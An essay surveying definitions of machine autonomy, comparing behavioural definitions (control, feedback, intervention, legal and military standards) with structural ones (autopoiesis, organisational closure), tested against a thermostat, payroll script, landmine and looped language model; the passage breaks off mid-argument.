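# Is machine autonomy a matter of behaviour or of internal structure, and is a program run in a loop autonomous?

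## What do people disagree about when they ask whether a machine is autonomous?

Autonomy means self-governance, and writers apply the word to persons, living cells, robot vacuum cleaners, weapons and computer programs. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed the term's use in artificial life, the field that builds and simulates lifelike systems, and found in *Autonomy* that most of these uses share a concern with self-governance. Writers differ widely, however, on what self-governance consists in. Some use a behavioural definition, judging whether a machine is autonomous by its inputs, its outputs and its interactions with its surroundings. Others use a structural definition, judging by the machine's internal parts and how they fit together. Both camps are usually talking about agents, meaning systems that take in information from an environment and act on it over time. They can agree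 on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

For machines, governance means control. The philosopher Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI, takes as the model the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. Self-governance is control over oneself, or over some part of one's activity, and a thing lacks autonomy to the extent that outside forces control it. Wheeler calls this a first approximation, because nobody controls all the forces that act on them, and a footballer who uses the wind to bend a free kick still controls the kick. Someone can also steer a self-controlling creature by arranging its surroundings, and the creature can still count as controlling itself.

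"External control" can mean that someone is intervening, that someone could intervene, or that someone set the goal and then left. *Robot as Legal Person* raises the difficult case of a robot that runs without constant monitoring while a human stands ready to take over. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. On that view, a program that ran untouched for a year would still not be autonomous if its owner could revoke its mandate. What counts as "external" also depends on where an analyst draws the boundary between the system and its environment, and moving that boundary may turn an outside controller into part of the system.

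### Automation, intelligence, persons and equations

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines automation and autonomy separately. A system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A system constrained by external intervention, control or oversight is heteronomous. By these definitions, a dishwasher is automated, and so is a self-driving car that chooses its lane and speed but not its purpose. The definitions do not clearly classify every system as autonomous or heteronomous. A weather buoy that nobody oversees, and that cannot change its task, is not autonomous, and it is heteronomous only if its original programming counts as external control.

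SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, does not use "autonomous" even for Level 5, a system that can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human reasonably could. *J3016* explains that robotics researchers once used the term for the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people later broadened it to cover the functioning of the whole system, which obscures whether a car depends on outside sources for its data. The standard adds that in law autonomy means self-governance, whereas driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users. Obedience is a fair reason to withhold the word, but running on algorithms is a poor one, since it would rule out every program before anyone had examined what the program does or how it works.

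Part of the confusion comes from roboticists and philosophers using the same term differently. According to Totschnig's *Fully autonomous AI* (2019), autonomy in robotics means operating without human guidance, and the machine's purpose is fixed beforehand. Philosophers generally mean something stronger, Kant's idea of giving oneself the law, so an autonomous agent decides its own goal. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself might change its final goal. The prevailing view in the literature on AI risk is that it could not do so rationally, because abandoning a goal is a bad way to achieve it. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* takes a position between the two definitions. It classes acting without human intervention as "mere automation" and requires that an autonomous system also compose and select among courses of action, using an understanding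 of itself and its situation.

Autonomy is also distinct from intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, the degree to which it acts independently of its user, from its capability, which is how well it performs on benchmarks. A chess engine that beats every human but moves only on request is very capable but has very little autonomy, while a robot lawnmower has a lot of autonomy and little capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also separates autonomy from agency. It counts changing an environment through tools as part of agency, and asking for approval as a matter of autonomy. An agent that has powerful tools but must check with its user before using them can therefore have more agency and less autonomy than one with weaker tools that can act without asking. *Robot as Legal Person* finds that people in the legal debate over robot personhood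 treat autonomy as a necessary consequence of intelligence and also confuse it with unpredictability. The second mistake is easy to see, because a machine under direct human control can also surprise its operator.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes personal autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Theories usually require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, often understood as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. Moral autonomy in Kant's sense is the narrower capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. *Moral zombies* argues that this kind of self-governance requires responsiveness to reasons. Personal autonomy has important moral consequences, including responsibility for one's acts and protection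 against paternalism, that nobody means to attribute to a lawnmower by calling it autonomous.

Philosophical debates about personal autonomy suggest that it may be hard to define autonomy by internal structure alone. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a person's desire is properly their own if they have a higher desire that it should move them to act. Critics ask what makes the higher desire the person's own. Appealing to a still higher desire starts an infinite regress, and manipulation could have corrupted the desires at every level. Several replies to the regress appeal to history and require that the person acquired the desire in the right way.

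Mathematicians use the word for something else entirely. A dynamical system consists of a set of times, a set of states, and a rule that carries the state at one time to the state at a later one. It is autonomous if the rule depends on the state alone, as in

dx/dt = f(x),

and non-autonomous if the rule also changes with time, as in

dx/dt = f(x, t).

Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, counts systems with inputs as non-autonomous, because an input from outside has the same effect as a rule that changes with time. This is the reverse of ordinary usage. Beer's model agent catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds using a network of fourteen simulated neurons, seven of which receive signals from distance sensors. Considered alone, the network is non-autonomous because it senses. If the equations also include the position of the falling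 object, the sensor signals follow from the state, so nothing enters from outside and the combined system of agent and object is autonomous. Froese and colleagues rightly set this meaning aside as unrelated to self-governance, but the example also shows that whether a system counts as autonomous can depend on where one draws its boundary.

### A function and the mechanism that computes it

Computer science has a precise version of the contrast between behaviour and structure. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, starts from the mathematical definition of a function as a set of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs. Two functions are equal if they contain the same pairs. The definition doesn't specify how to get from an input to its output, but a real machine has to do this in some particular way, which is its mechanism.

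Two sorting procedures can compute the same function by different mechanisms. Given the list 3, 1, 2, bubblesort compares neighbours and swaps any pair that is out of order. It swaps 3 with 1, giving 1, 3, 2, then swaps 3 with 2, giving 1, 2, 3, and stops after a pass with no swaps. Quicksort picks one item, say the 2, moves smaller items to its left and larger items to its right, and then sorts each side in the same way. Here each side has only one item, so the list is sorted. The two procedures return the same result for every list, but the difference in mechanism matters to engineers because bubblesort can need about half a million comparisons on a badly ordered list of a thousand items, while quicksort typically needs around eleven thousand.

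Teaching notes from the University of Washington treat two such programs as equivalent. All that counts is that they give the same answers and have the same side-effects wherever another program calls them, and the notes class running time and internal data as "unobservable". For a programmer replacing one sorting routine with another, that is a sensible convention. Carried over to autonomy it has a strong consequence: two machines with the same behaviour must both be autonomous or both not, whatever is going on inside them. People who hold a structural definition reject exactly this. (The convention needs some adjusting for machines in the world, where a robot that brakes an hour late has plainly behaved differently from one that brakes on time.)

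Nobody can observe a whole function, only some of its input-output pairs. A program that had merely stored the answers to a thousand test lists would pass a test on those lists and fail on the next one. Dovetail makes the general point that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not extend to others, whereas a system's internal structure determines everything it could do. This is why it matters whether, as Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* conjectures, a system that behaves like an agent is probably built like one.

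Structure is hard to define precisely. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) places algorithms on a level between programs and functions. Many slightly different programs implement mergesort, many others implement quicksort, and all of them compute the sorting function. An algorithm is then a class of programs that are similar enough to count as the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise relation can define "similar enough", and describes pairs of programs over which reasonable people can disagree. So while it is clear what it means for two machines to have the same function, "the same structure" has an exact meaning only after somebody has chosen a level of detail. Anyone who defines autonomy by structure has to make that choice and defend it.

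### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese and colleagues sorted the definitions they found into two classes. Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment. A system can have it even if a designer simply stipulated which parts, such as a chassis and wheels, count as the robot. A system has constitutive autonomy when its own processes produce and maintain it as a distinct unit, as a living cell does by making its own membrane. The idea of constitutive autonomy comes from theoretical biology in the 1970s, and one of its originators, Francisco Varela, later extended it beyond living things.

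Critics of behavioural autonomy complain that it applies to so many things that the word conveys little. The approach is attractive because it covers both animals and robots, but it makes it hard to specify what makes them autonomous, and its requirements are often trivial to meet. Some engineers apply the word even to a Mars rover that people drive by remote control. Under Stan Franklin's well-known formula, a creature need only sense its environment and act to further its own agenda, and Franklin himself gave the thermostat as an example.

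Constitutive autonomy has the opposite fault. Its defenders can define it with some precision, but their definition excludes all the robots of the day and most, if not all, artificial agents, because the existence of these machines as units doesn't depend on their operation. A robot stays intact when it is switched off, whereas a cell that stops working breaks down. Researchers have simulated self-producing systems since 1974, but they dispute whether a simulated system really produces itself or is only a model of one that does. This is uncomfortable for artificial life researchers, who hoped to learn what autonomy is by building it.

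The complaint applies to constitutive autonomy but not to every structural definition, since some are strict but still allow for artificial agents. Margaret Boden, whose account Wheeler sets out, also defines autonomy by internal structure. She asks how far an agent's experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise from within rather than from an outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Machines can have all of these properties to some degree. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires an agent to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it.

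Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo propose giving a system a position on two separate dimensions, behavioural and constitutive autonomy, instead of choosing between them. This helps clarify some muddled questions, such as whether the artificial agents of 2007 were more autonomous than those of the early 1990s. They answer that the agents were more autonomous behaviourally, but that the great majority of research had not even tackled the problem of constitutive autonomy.

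The two dimensions seem to be of different kinds. Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees, though nobody has settled the units. Froese and colleagues suggest measuring stability with methods from dynamical systems theory, such as timing how long a system takes to return to a state after a disturbance. Self-production, however, seems to be all or nothing. Varela held that a system either is self-producing or is not, and that "there are not and cannot be intermediate systems". If he is right, the second dimension can separate bacteria from robots, none of which are self-producing, but it can't be used to compare robots with each other.

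The paper mentions several ways of treating autonomy as a matter of degree instead of all or nothing. Mark Bickhard counts the kinds and degrees of a system's active contribution to its own persistence. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno look at how many of the constraints on a system the system itself generates. A third possibility is to rank systems by their organisation, from negative feedback through homeostasis (holding some internal quantity steady) to full self-production, though Froese and his co-authors admit that these levels need better definitions. It is also unclear whether these scales still measure the same thing. A machine that recharges its own battery contributes to its own persistence but does not produce itself even slightly, so someone who agrees with Varela can accept Bickhard's scale and deny that it measures constitutive autonomy.

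The two-dimensional scheme also can't determine which dimension to use in deciding whether a given machine is autonomous, so we have to argue that from cases.

### Four machines

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on below a set point and off above it. Its actions therefore affect what it senses later, which engineers call feedback.

A payroll script starts on a timer at the end of the month, reads the hours each employee worked, calculates the wages and sends the payments, all without anyone operating it.

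A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible history of observations, whatever mechanism computes it. The simplest form of policy is a look-up table, which lists each history with its action.

When a language model is run in a loop, ordinary software called a harness calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output, and stores the results for the next call. The model itself is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls and its output depends only on the text it receives.

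## Can autonomy be judged from what a machine does without outside control?

Someone who defines autonomy by behaviour could decide whether the payroll script is autonomous without reading its code. They would record its inputs and outputs and find out whether anybody steered it in between. The same procedure works for a dog, a person or a lawnmower, whereas a definition based on neurons or on circuits would exclude some of these.

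Behaviour is also often all that an observer can examine. Software companies bar nearly all users from reading the code, as the philosopher Luciano Floridi notes in *The Ethics of Information*, so most people could never apply a definition of autonomy that depended on the code.

There is also a practical reason to judge autonomy by what a machine does without outside control. Porter (2021), in a philosophy thesis, starts from the fact that autonomous systems act in the world independently of direct human control, and asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when one causes harm that nobody foresaw. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, focus on "decision autonomy", a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. They want to measure it because it bears on what damage an AI agent could do, which safeguards it needs, and how to divide liability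 between its users and developers.

This argument is stronger for responsibility than for risk. Investigators deciding who was in charge when a car hit a pedestrian need to know who could have braked, but how the car chose its speed hardly matters. Knowing how the car works would help them judge whether it will hit somebody else, because they have to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has observed.

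### Purpose and feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets out the behavioural method in a very pure form. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Such a device can use only the aircraft's movements, which may be why its builders were so comfortable leaving out the pilot's mind.

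"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" studies an object through its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. The paper deliberately omits the object's structure and treats the study of structure as a separate method. It defines purpose, not autonomy, but many later definitions of autonomy mention goals, and the paper tests how far an observer can identify a goal from outside.

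"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour through a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its own output, and otherwise passive, so a soaring bird is as passive as a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. Purposeful behaviour may use feedback from the goal, and behaviour that uses feedback may be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse shows prediction because it runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only moves towards where a source is now. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

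Feedback is central to this scheme. A target-seeking torpedo receives signals from the ship and turns to reduce the gap between its heading and the ship's position. This is negative feedback, since the signal works against the error. If the correction is too large, the machine overshoots by more each time. A machine that is 10 degrees off course and always corrects by half its error will next be 5 degrees off, then 2.5. If it corrects by two and a half times its error, it will next be 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the original side, and so on until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a machine that overshoots like this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This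 counts in favour of their method, which led to a hypothesis about the brain without considering what brains are made of.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that a clock is orderly but has no purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A payroll script run on a timer is much like a clock. It starts when the date arrives and stops after the last payment, and it would do the same if the bank rejected every payment. However, the paper also describes a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal to correct the strike, and classes this as purposeful behaviour without feedback. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Perhaps it means only that signals from the goal are necessary at some time, and the snake saw the frog before it struck. In that case the script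 may also have a purpose, since it reads the employees' hours before it pays them. A programmer could settle the matter by adding a few lines that check each employee's account and resend any payment that failed. Errors would then guide the script as they guide a target-seeking torpedo, and starting on a timer would not count against it.

Feedback from a goal doesn't seem to be necessary for purpose. Someone can search for a letter that a relative burned last year, and a burned letter sends no signals. Feedback also isn't sufficient for autonomy. A sailor could steer a torpedo by wire, watching the ship and correcting the torpedo's course by hand, and it might follow exactly the same track as one that steered itself. To tell them apart, an observer has to examine the inputs as well as the movement, to find out where the corrections come from. The behavioural method allows this because a signal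 along a wire is an input.

### Predicting a machine as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require feedback. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates from the laws of physics, and someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its position and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Hardly anybody could follow the calculations of a chess program, but a decent player can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

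Dennett holds that a system is an agent in the only sense that matters if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and no other available method does as well. He thinks it is a mistake to ask further whether such a system *really* has beliefs and desires. Whether a system meets this test depends partly on who is predicting. Martians who could calculate all human behaviour from physics would not need to credit people with beliefs. Dennett nevertheless holds that the patterns the intentional stance picks out are objective, because how well the strategy works on a system is a fact about that system.

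The strategy works on the payroll script only while nothing goes wrong. If the file of hours is missing, a system that wanted the staff to be paid would look for a copy or ask someone. The script stops and prints an error message, as anyone taking the design stance would expect.

The intentional stance can identify behaviour that looks like an agent's, but autonomy requires a further condition about control. A child at a puppet show can predict that an angry puppet with a stick will hit the crocodile. The prediction succeeds because the puppeteer makes the puppet act as if it were angry, and nobody thinks the puppet governs itself.

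### Definitions from robotics

Roboticists usually put the condition about control first. Froese and colleagues quote Rolf Pfeifer's first design principle for autonomous agents, from 1996, that they must be "able to function without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". The payroll script meets this condition if "instruction" means telling a machine what to do while it runs. If writing the program also counts as instruction, the script fails, but so does every programmed robot. Pfeifer probably didn't mean that, since he was advising people who build robots.

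Randall Beer's 1995 definition is more demanding. It requires an autonomous agent to have a body, act to satisfy internal or external goals, and interact continuously with its environment over the long term. Beer intended a broad class that includes at least all animals and autonomous robots. The script pursues an external goal by its own actions, but it meets the other two requirements less well than a thermostat does, because it has no body in the ordinary sense and its twelve short runs a year are not continuous interaction.

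Rodney Brooks used "autonomy" for untethered robots, which carry all their energy and computing power on board. By this standard, a robot that sends its camera images to a language model in a distant data centre isn't autonomous, even if no human ever intervenes. Whether that is right depends on whether the data centre counts as part of the robot. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano complained that an agent "can hardly be said to be autonomous" when the experimenter has largely dictated its behaviour, and they expected autonomous systems to devise their own goals. They cared about where a robot's behaviour came from, which no recording of its movements could show.

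The companies that sell language-model agents don't agree on a definition either. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which fits the payroll script. Anthropic's definition covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The script doesn't meet this definition because it has no language model and its steps run in a fixed order. Anthropic's definition is partly structural, since it requires a language model and puts that model in control.

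### Changing state without a stimulus

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define autonomy without reference to goals. They require an agent to be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. They wanted a concept of moral agency that did not depend on free will or mental states, and they define all three conditions without referring to either.

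All three conditions apply only at a level of abstraction, which is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Floridi, in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, gives the example of a traffic light. The right observable for a driver is a colour with the values red, amber and green, while for someone building the light it is a wavelength. Both descriptions are correct, but some questions make sense only at one level.

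Whether something is autonomous can therefore change with the description. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, say that a swinging pendulum appears autonomous if the observer leaves out gravity and air resistance, because it keeps changing position and nothing seems to be acting on it. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi classifies various objects by how they would look in about thirty seconds of video. The pendulum is again autonomous. A rock meets none of the conditions, a postbox is only interactive, and an ordinary human being meets all three. The thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. (It is odd to call it adaptable, since an ordinary thermostat follows the same rule throughout its life.)

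Floridi's longest example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has one box for each of 304 board positions, and coloured beads in the box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw they duplicate those beads, and after a win they quadruple them. Eventually Menace never loses. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the machine's way of playing change, so at that level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see the beads finds that the rule stays fixed and only the contents of the boxes change. At that level Menace isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent, although Floridi classes it as autonomous at both levels.

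Whether the payroll script is autonomous depends on where its timer is. If the clock is part of the script, the script changes state by itself at the end of the month and is autonomous. If the operating system keeps the time and wakes the script, the script only responds to a signal and isn't autonomous. An engineer could move the timer from one place to the other in a few minutes without the employees noticing.

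Choosing a level of description to suit one's purpose is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that behavioural definitions need no access to a machine's internal structure. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) applies Floridi and Sanders's own method from the designer's position, and concludes that an agent controlled by a table it can't modify is not a moral agent. The designer can see the table even if the user can't. For deciding who is to blame, the designer's level looks like the right one, and it includes the code.

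A more serious problem is that this definition of autonomy leaves out control. Suppose a pilot flies a drone by joystick, and a light on the drone blinks on an internal timer. The drone changes state without a stimulus several times a minute, so it is autonomous by this definition, even though the pilot decides everywhere it goes. Floridi and Sanders have defined spontaneity, which a self-governing machine may well need but which is far from enough for self-government.

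### Laws, standards and weapons

Officials have mostly defined autonomy by the absence of human involvement. The EU AI Act applies to systems with varying levels of autonomy, which one of its explanatory recitals describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, this excludes systems that work solely under full manual control. The payroll script easily meets the condition. It probably still isn't an AI system under the Act, because the Act also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the same recital excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. European legislators therefore relied very little on autonomy to exclude ordinary software, and relied instead on inference, which is a condition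 about how the system works.

In 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined a fully autonomous system as one "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention" (quoted by Cihon and colleagues). The script is fully autonomous by this definition, since its scope is one payroll. A narrow scope makes the definition easy to meet, so NIST also described levels of autonomy that depend on the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment. The script would rank near the bottom of those levels.

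The most consequential definition is probably the one in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition, as it appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. The definitions may soon change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t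 Need an Overhaul* reported in July 2026 that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons also applies fairly well to a payroll script. If the personnel department supplies the list of people to pay, it has selected the script's "targets", so the script is semi-autonomous. A program that searched the company's accounts for suspicious transactions and froze them would be autonomous, even if it ran on the same timer and had fewer lines of code. Who selects the targets seems a better test of autonomy than whether a human is absent, because it distinguishes programs that make decisions from those that only carry them out.

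Applying the test to weapons is harder. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described the drone's use against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which the manufacturer disputes. The American Altius drone can reportedly execute a whole mission by itself, but its manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each strike. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on its technical capacity and partly on somebody's choice to let it use that capacity. The directive leaves unclear whether "can" refers to what a weapon's technology could do or to what its configuration permits. The Altius can select and engage targets without an operator only in the first sense.

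### A stop button that nobody presses

Much of this disagreement depends on which kind of external control a definition rules out. Suppose a robot lawnmower has a stop button. Its owner sets it to keep the grass at four centimetres, sits in the garden all summer and never presses the button.

If autonomy means that nobody intervenes, the mower is autonomous all summer. If it means that nobody could intervene, the mower is never autonomous, because the owner could stop it at any moment. If it means that nobody else set the goal, the mower isn't autonomous either, and removing the stop button wouldn't change that.

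The Defense Department's directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if its operator doesn't have to intervene, so a supervised weapon with an unused override qualifies. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would not count the same weapon as autonomous, because it denies autonomy to anything over which somebody retains authority. For Nolfi and Floreano, the answer would depend on who chose the target.

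A machine's autonomy is better judged by whether it can do its job without intervention than by whether anybody actually intervenes. Interventions are easy to observe, but they can depend on luck. Suppose a robot mower runs untouched throughout July, and in August its owner stops it because a hedgehog has wandered onto the lawn. If autonomy required that nobody intervene, the mower would have lost its autonomy in August without having changed at all. Observers can test whether a machine is able to work without intervention by leaving it alone in a variety of conditions.

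It is harder to tell by watching whether anybody *could* intervene. If the wire behind the button has broken, the mower cuts the grass as before, and a summer of observation would miss the difference unless somebody pressed the button. The difference is still a fact about inputs and outputs, so a behavioural definition can include it. Whether anybody could intervene can also change while the machine stays the same, for example when the owner goes indoors. Requiring that nobody at all could intervene is too strong, because the police could stop almost any pedestrian, and pedestrians are still autonomous when the police are nearby.

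Who set the goal is a question about the mower's history. Imagine a second mower identical to the first, except that a lightning strike, not an owner, left it set to four centimetres. The two mowers will always behave the same way, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. Nobody set the second mower's goal, but it would be strange to call the mower self-governing for that reason. The goal doesn't seem to belong to the mower in any sense, and explaining what would make it the mower's own probably requires saying something about how the mower works.

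These differences affect the argument from responsibility. An owner who watches the mower approach a hedgehog and doesn't press the button shares the blame for what happens, so responsibility depends greatly on who could have intervened. Under most behavioural definitions, autonomy depends instead on whether anyone does intervene or needs to. A weapon may qualify as fully autonomous under Directive 3000.09 while an officer sits in front of an override switch, so the classification does not show that nobody was in charge.

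### Thermostats and landmines

Critics who find behavioural definitions of autonomy too broad usually cite the thermostat and the landmine, but these definitions differ in what they count as autonomous.

| Definition | Thermostat | Landmine |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: purpose with feedback | Passes, because the room's temperature corrects it | Fails, because nothing guides it towards a goal |
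| Pfeifer: no intervention, supervision or instruction | Passes | Passes |
| Beer: goals and continuous interaction | Passes | Doubtful, because its only action destroys it |
| Floridi and Sanders: change without a stimulus | Fails, because it waits for the temperature to change | Fails, because it waits for someone to step on it |
| NIST: full autonomy within a defined scope | Passes | Passes |
| Directive 3000.09, going by its definition alone | Is not a weapon | Passes, if a pressure plate can "select" a target |

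Only the definition that Floridi and Sanders give keeps both out, and it lets in the pendulum.

One reply is that behavioural autonomy comes in degrees, as Froese and colleagues hold. On this view, a thermostat has a little autonomy, and a wind-up toy mouse has more than a puppet. This is plausible, but it needs a scale. The obvious scale is how long a machine can go without human intervention, but that would absurdly make a landmine that has lain in a field for forty years more autonomous than any robot ever built.

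NIST's levels avoid this by taking into account how complex the mission is and how difficult the environment is, but they then risk measuring capability instead of autonomy. A better scale might be the range of conditions in which a machine keeps to its task without help. A machine can have a wide range and still perform badly, like a mower that copes with rain, slopes and garden furniture but cuts the grass poorly. The landmine has a very narrow range because it responds to only one kind of event, in one way, and only once.

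The other reply is that autonomy is relative to a task. A thermostat is autonomous at keeping a room at 20 degrees, but not at choosing that temperature. A landmine is autonomous at exploding under a weight, but not at deciding whom to kill, because it can't tell a soldier from a farmer. This removes most of the apparent paradox, but whether a machine counts as autonomous then depends on how someone describes its task. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The drones then hunt the tanks down one at a time. If the task was to attack those tanks, the drones are still carrying out the commander's selection. If the task was to attack the formation, which no longer exists, then the same behaviour arguably means the drones are choosing targets for themselves.

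It may also be reasonable to count a landmine as autonomous. People campaign against landmines largely because nobody controls them once they are in the ground, and a definition meant to track risk ought to include them. A definition that allowed only a yes or no would be a problem, because it would put a landmine and a self-driving car in the same class with no further distinction. We can usefully describe either machine by stating its task, the range of conditions it operates in and who could intervene.

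This description still leaves out how a machine handles the conditions in its range. A programmer could add responses to the payroll script for every failure anyone in the company can think of, and each one would make the script slightly more autonomous. People who define autonomy by internal organisation think that no number of these additions would make the script autonomous.

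## Does autonomy require a particular internal organisation?

People who think that extra responses could never make the payroll script autonomous disagree about what it lacks. Some say it doesn't produce or maintain itself, some that its goals belong to somebody else, some that it has learned nothing from experience, and some that it can't assess its own motives. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A bacterium maintains itself without having learned how, and a program can learn to play a game even though it doesn't maintain itself.

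### Self-production

In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making, to describe how a living cell is organised. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue, so if either fails, the other soon does too.

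Varela extended the idea beyond cells in his 1978 closure thesis, which states that "every autonomous system is organizationally closed". A system is organisationally closed if its processes depend on each other for their own generation and together make the system a recognisable unit. As Froese and colleagues point out, this is essentially the definition of autopoiesis without the implication that the processes physically make and destroy things. A closed system can still exchange material with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gets rid of waste. The thesis makes closure necessary for autonomy without making it sufficient.

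The case for closure starts from the "self" in self-government. If a designer stipulates which parts count as the robot, it is unclear what is governing itself. An organism, by contrast, keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, and Varela (1997) argued that its identity is the point of reference for its interactions with them. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to keep going, not because of the molecule alone. Varela concluded that living things bring significance into the world and are autonomous rather than directed from outside.

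Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that writers often confuse closure with feedback. A thermostat has feedback but not closure, because none of its parts produces or repairs another.

Rubin and his co-authors follow the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen in defining closure by what makes a system's parts. If a catalyst turns food into a product, something must have made the catalyst, and something else must have made that. In a factory, this regress leads to outside toolmakers and their suppliers. Rosen argued that in an organism it leads back to the organism itself, which makes its own catalysts.

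Researchers disagree about whether a program could be closed in this way. Rubin and colleagues hold that no algorithm can fully capture closure, though computers can simulate aspects of it. They offer this as an interpretation, and their own survey includes accounts on which closure is computable. On Stuart Kauffman's account, for example, a set of molecules is closed if each one either arrives as food or comes from reactions that other members of the set catalyse. A computer can check a list of reactions for such a set. The first computer model of autopoiesis, from 1974, doesn't settle the dispute, because its essential catalysts came from outside the simulated system.

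None of the four example machines is organisationally closed. The thermostat and the payroll script stay as they are when nobody runs them, and the look-up table is only a list. The language model is a large file of numbers that its loop reads but doesn't maintain.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned these ideas into a test. They noticed that most definitions of an agent describe a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They therefore require an agent to define its own individuality, to be the active source of its interaction with the environment, and to regulate that interaction by its own norms. This sense of "agent" is much stricter than the usual one, and it includes autonomy, since an agent must be an autonomous organisation that helps sustain itself by adapting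 how it interacts with its environment.

Their argument for individuality is that a robot counts as one thing only because somebody finds it useful to group its parts, as we might call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace". The observer who groups them must also be an individual. If a second observer had to pick out the first, a third would have to pick out the second, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because the regress stops at the first human who looks at the robot.

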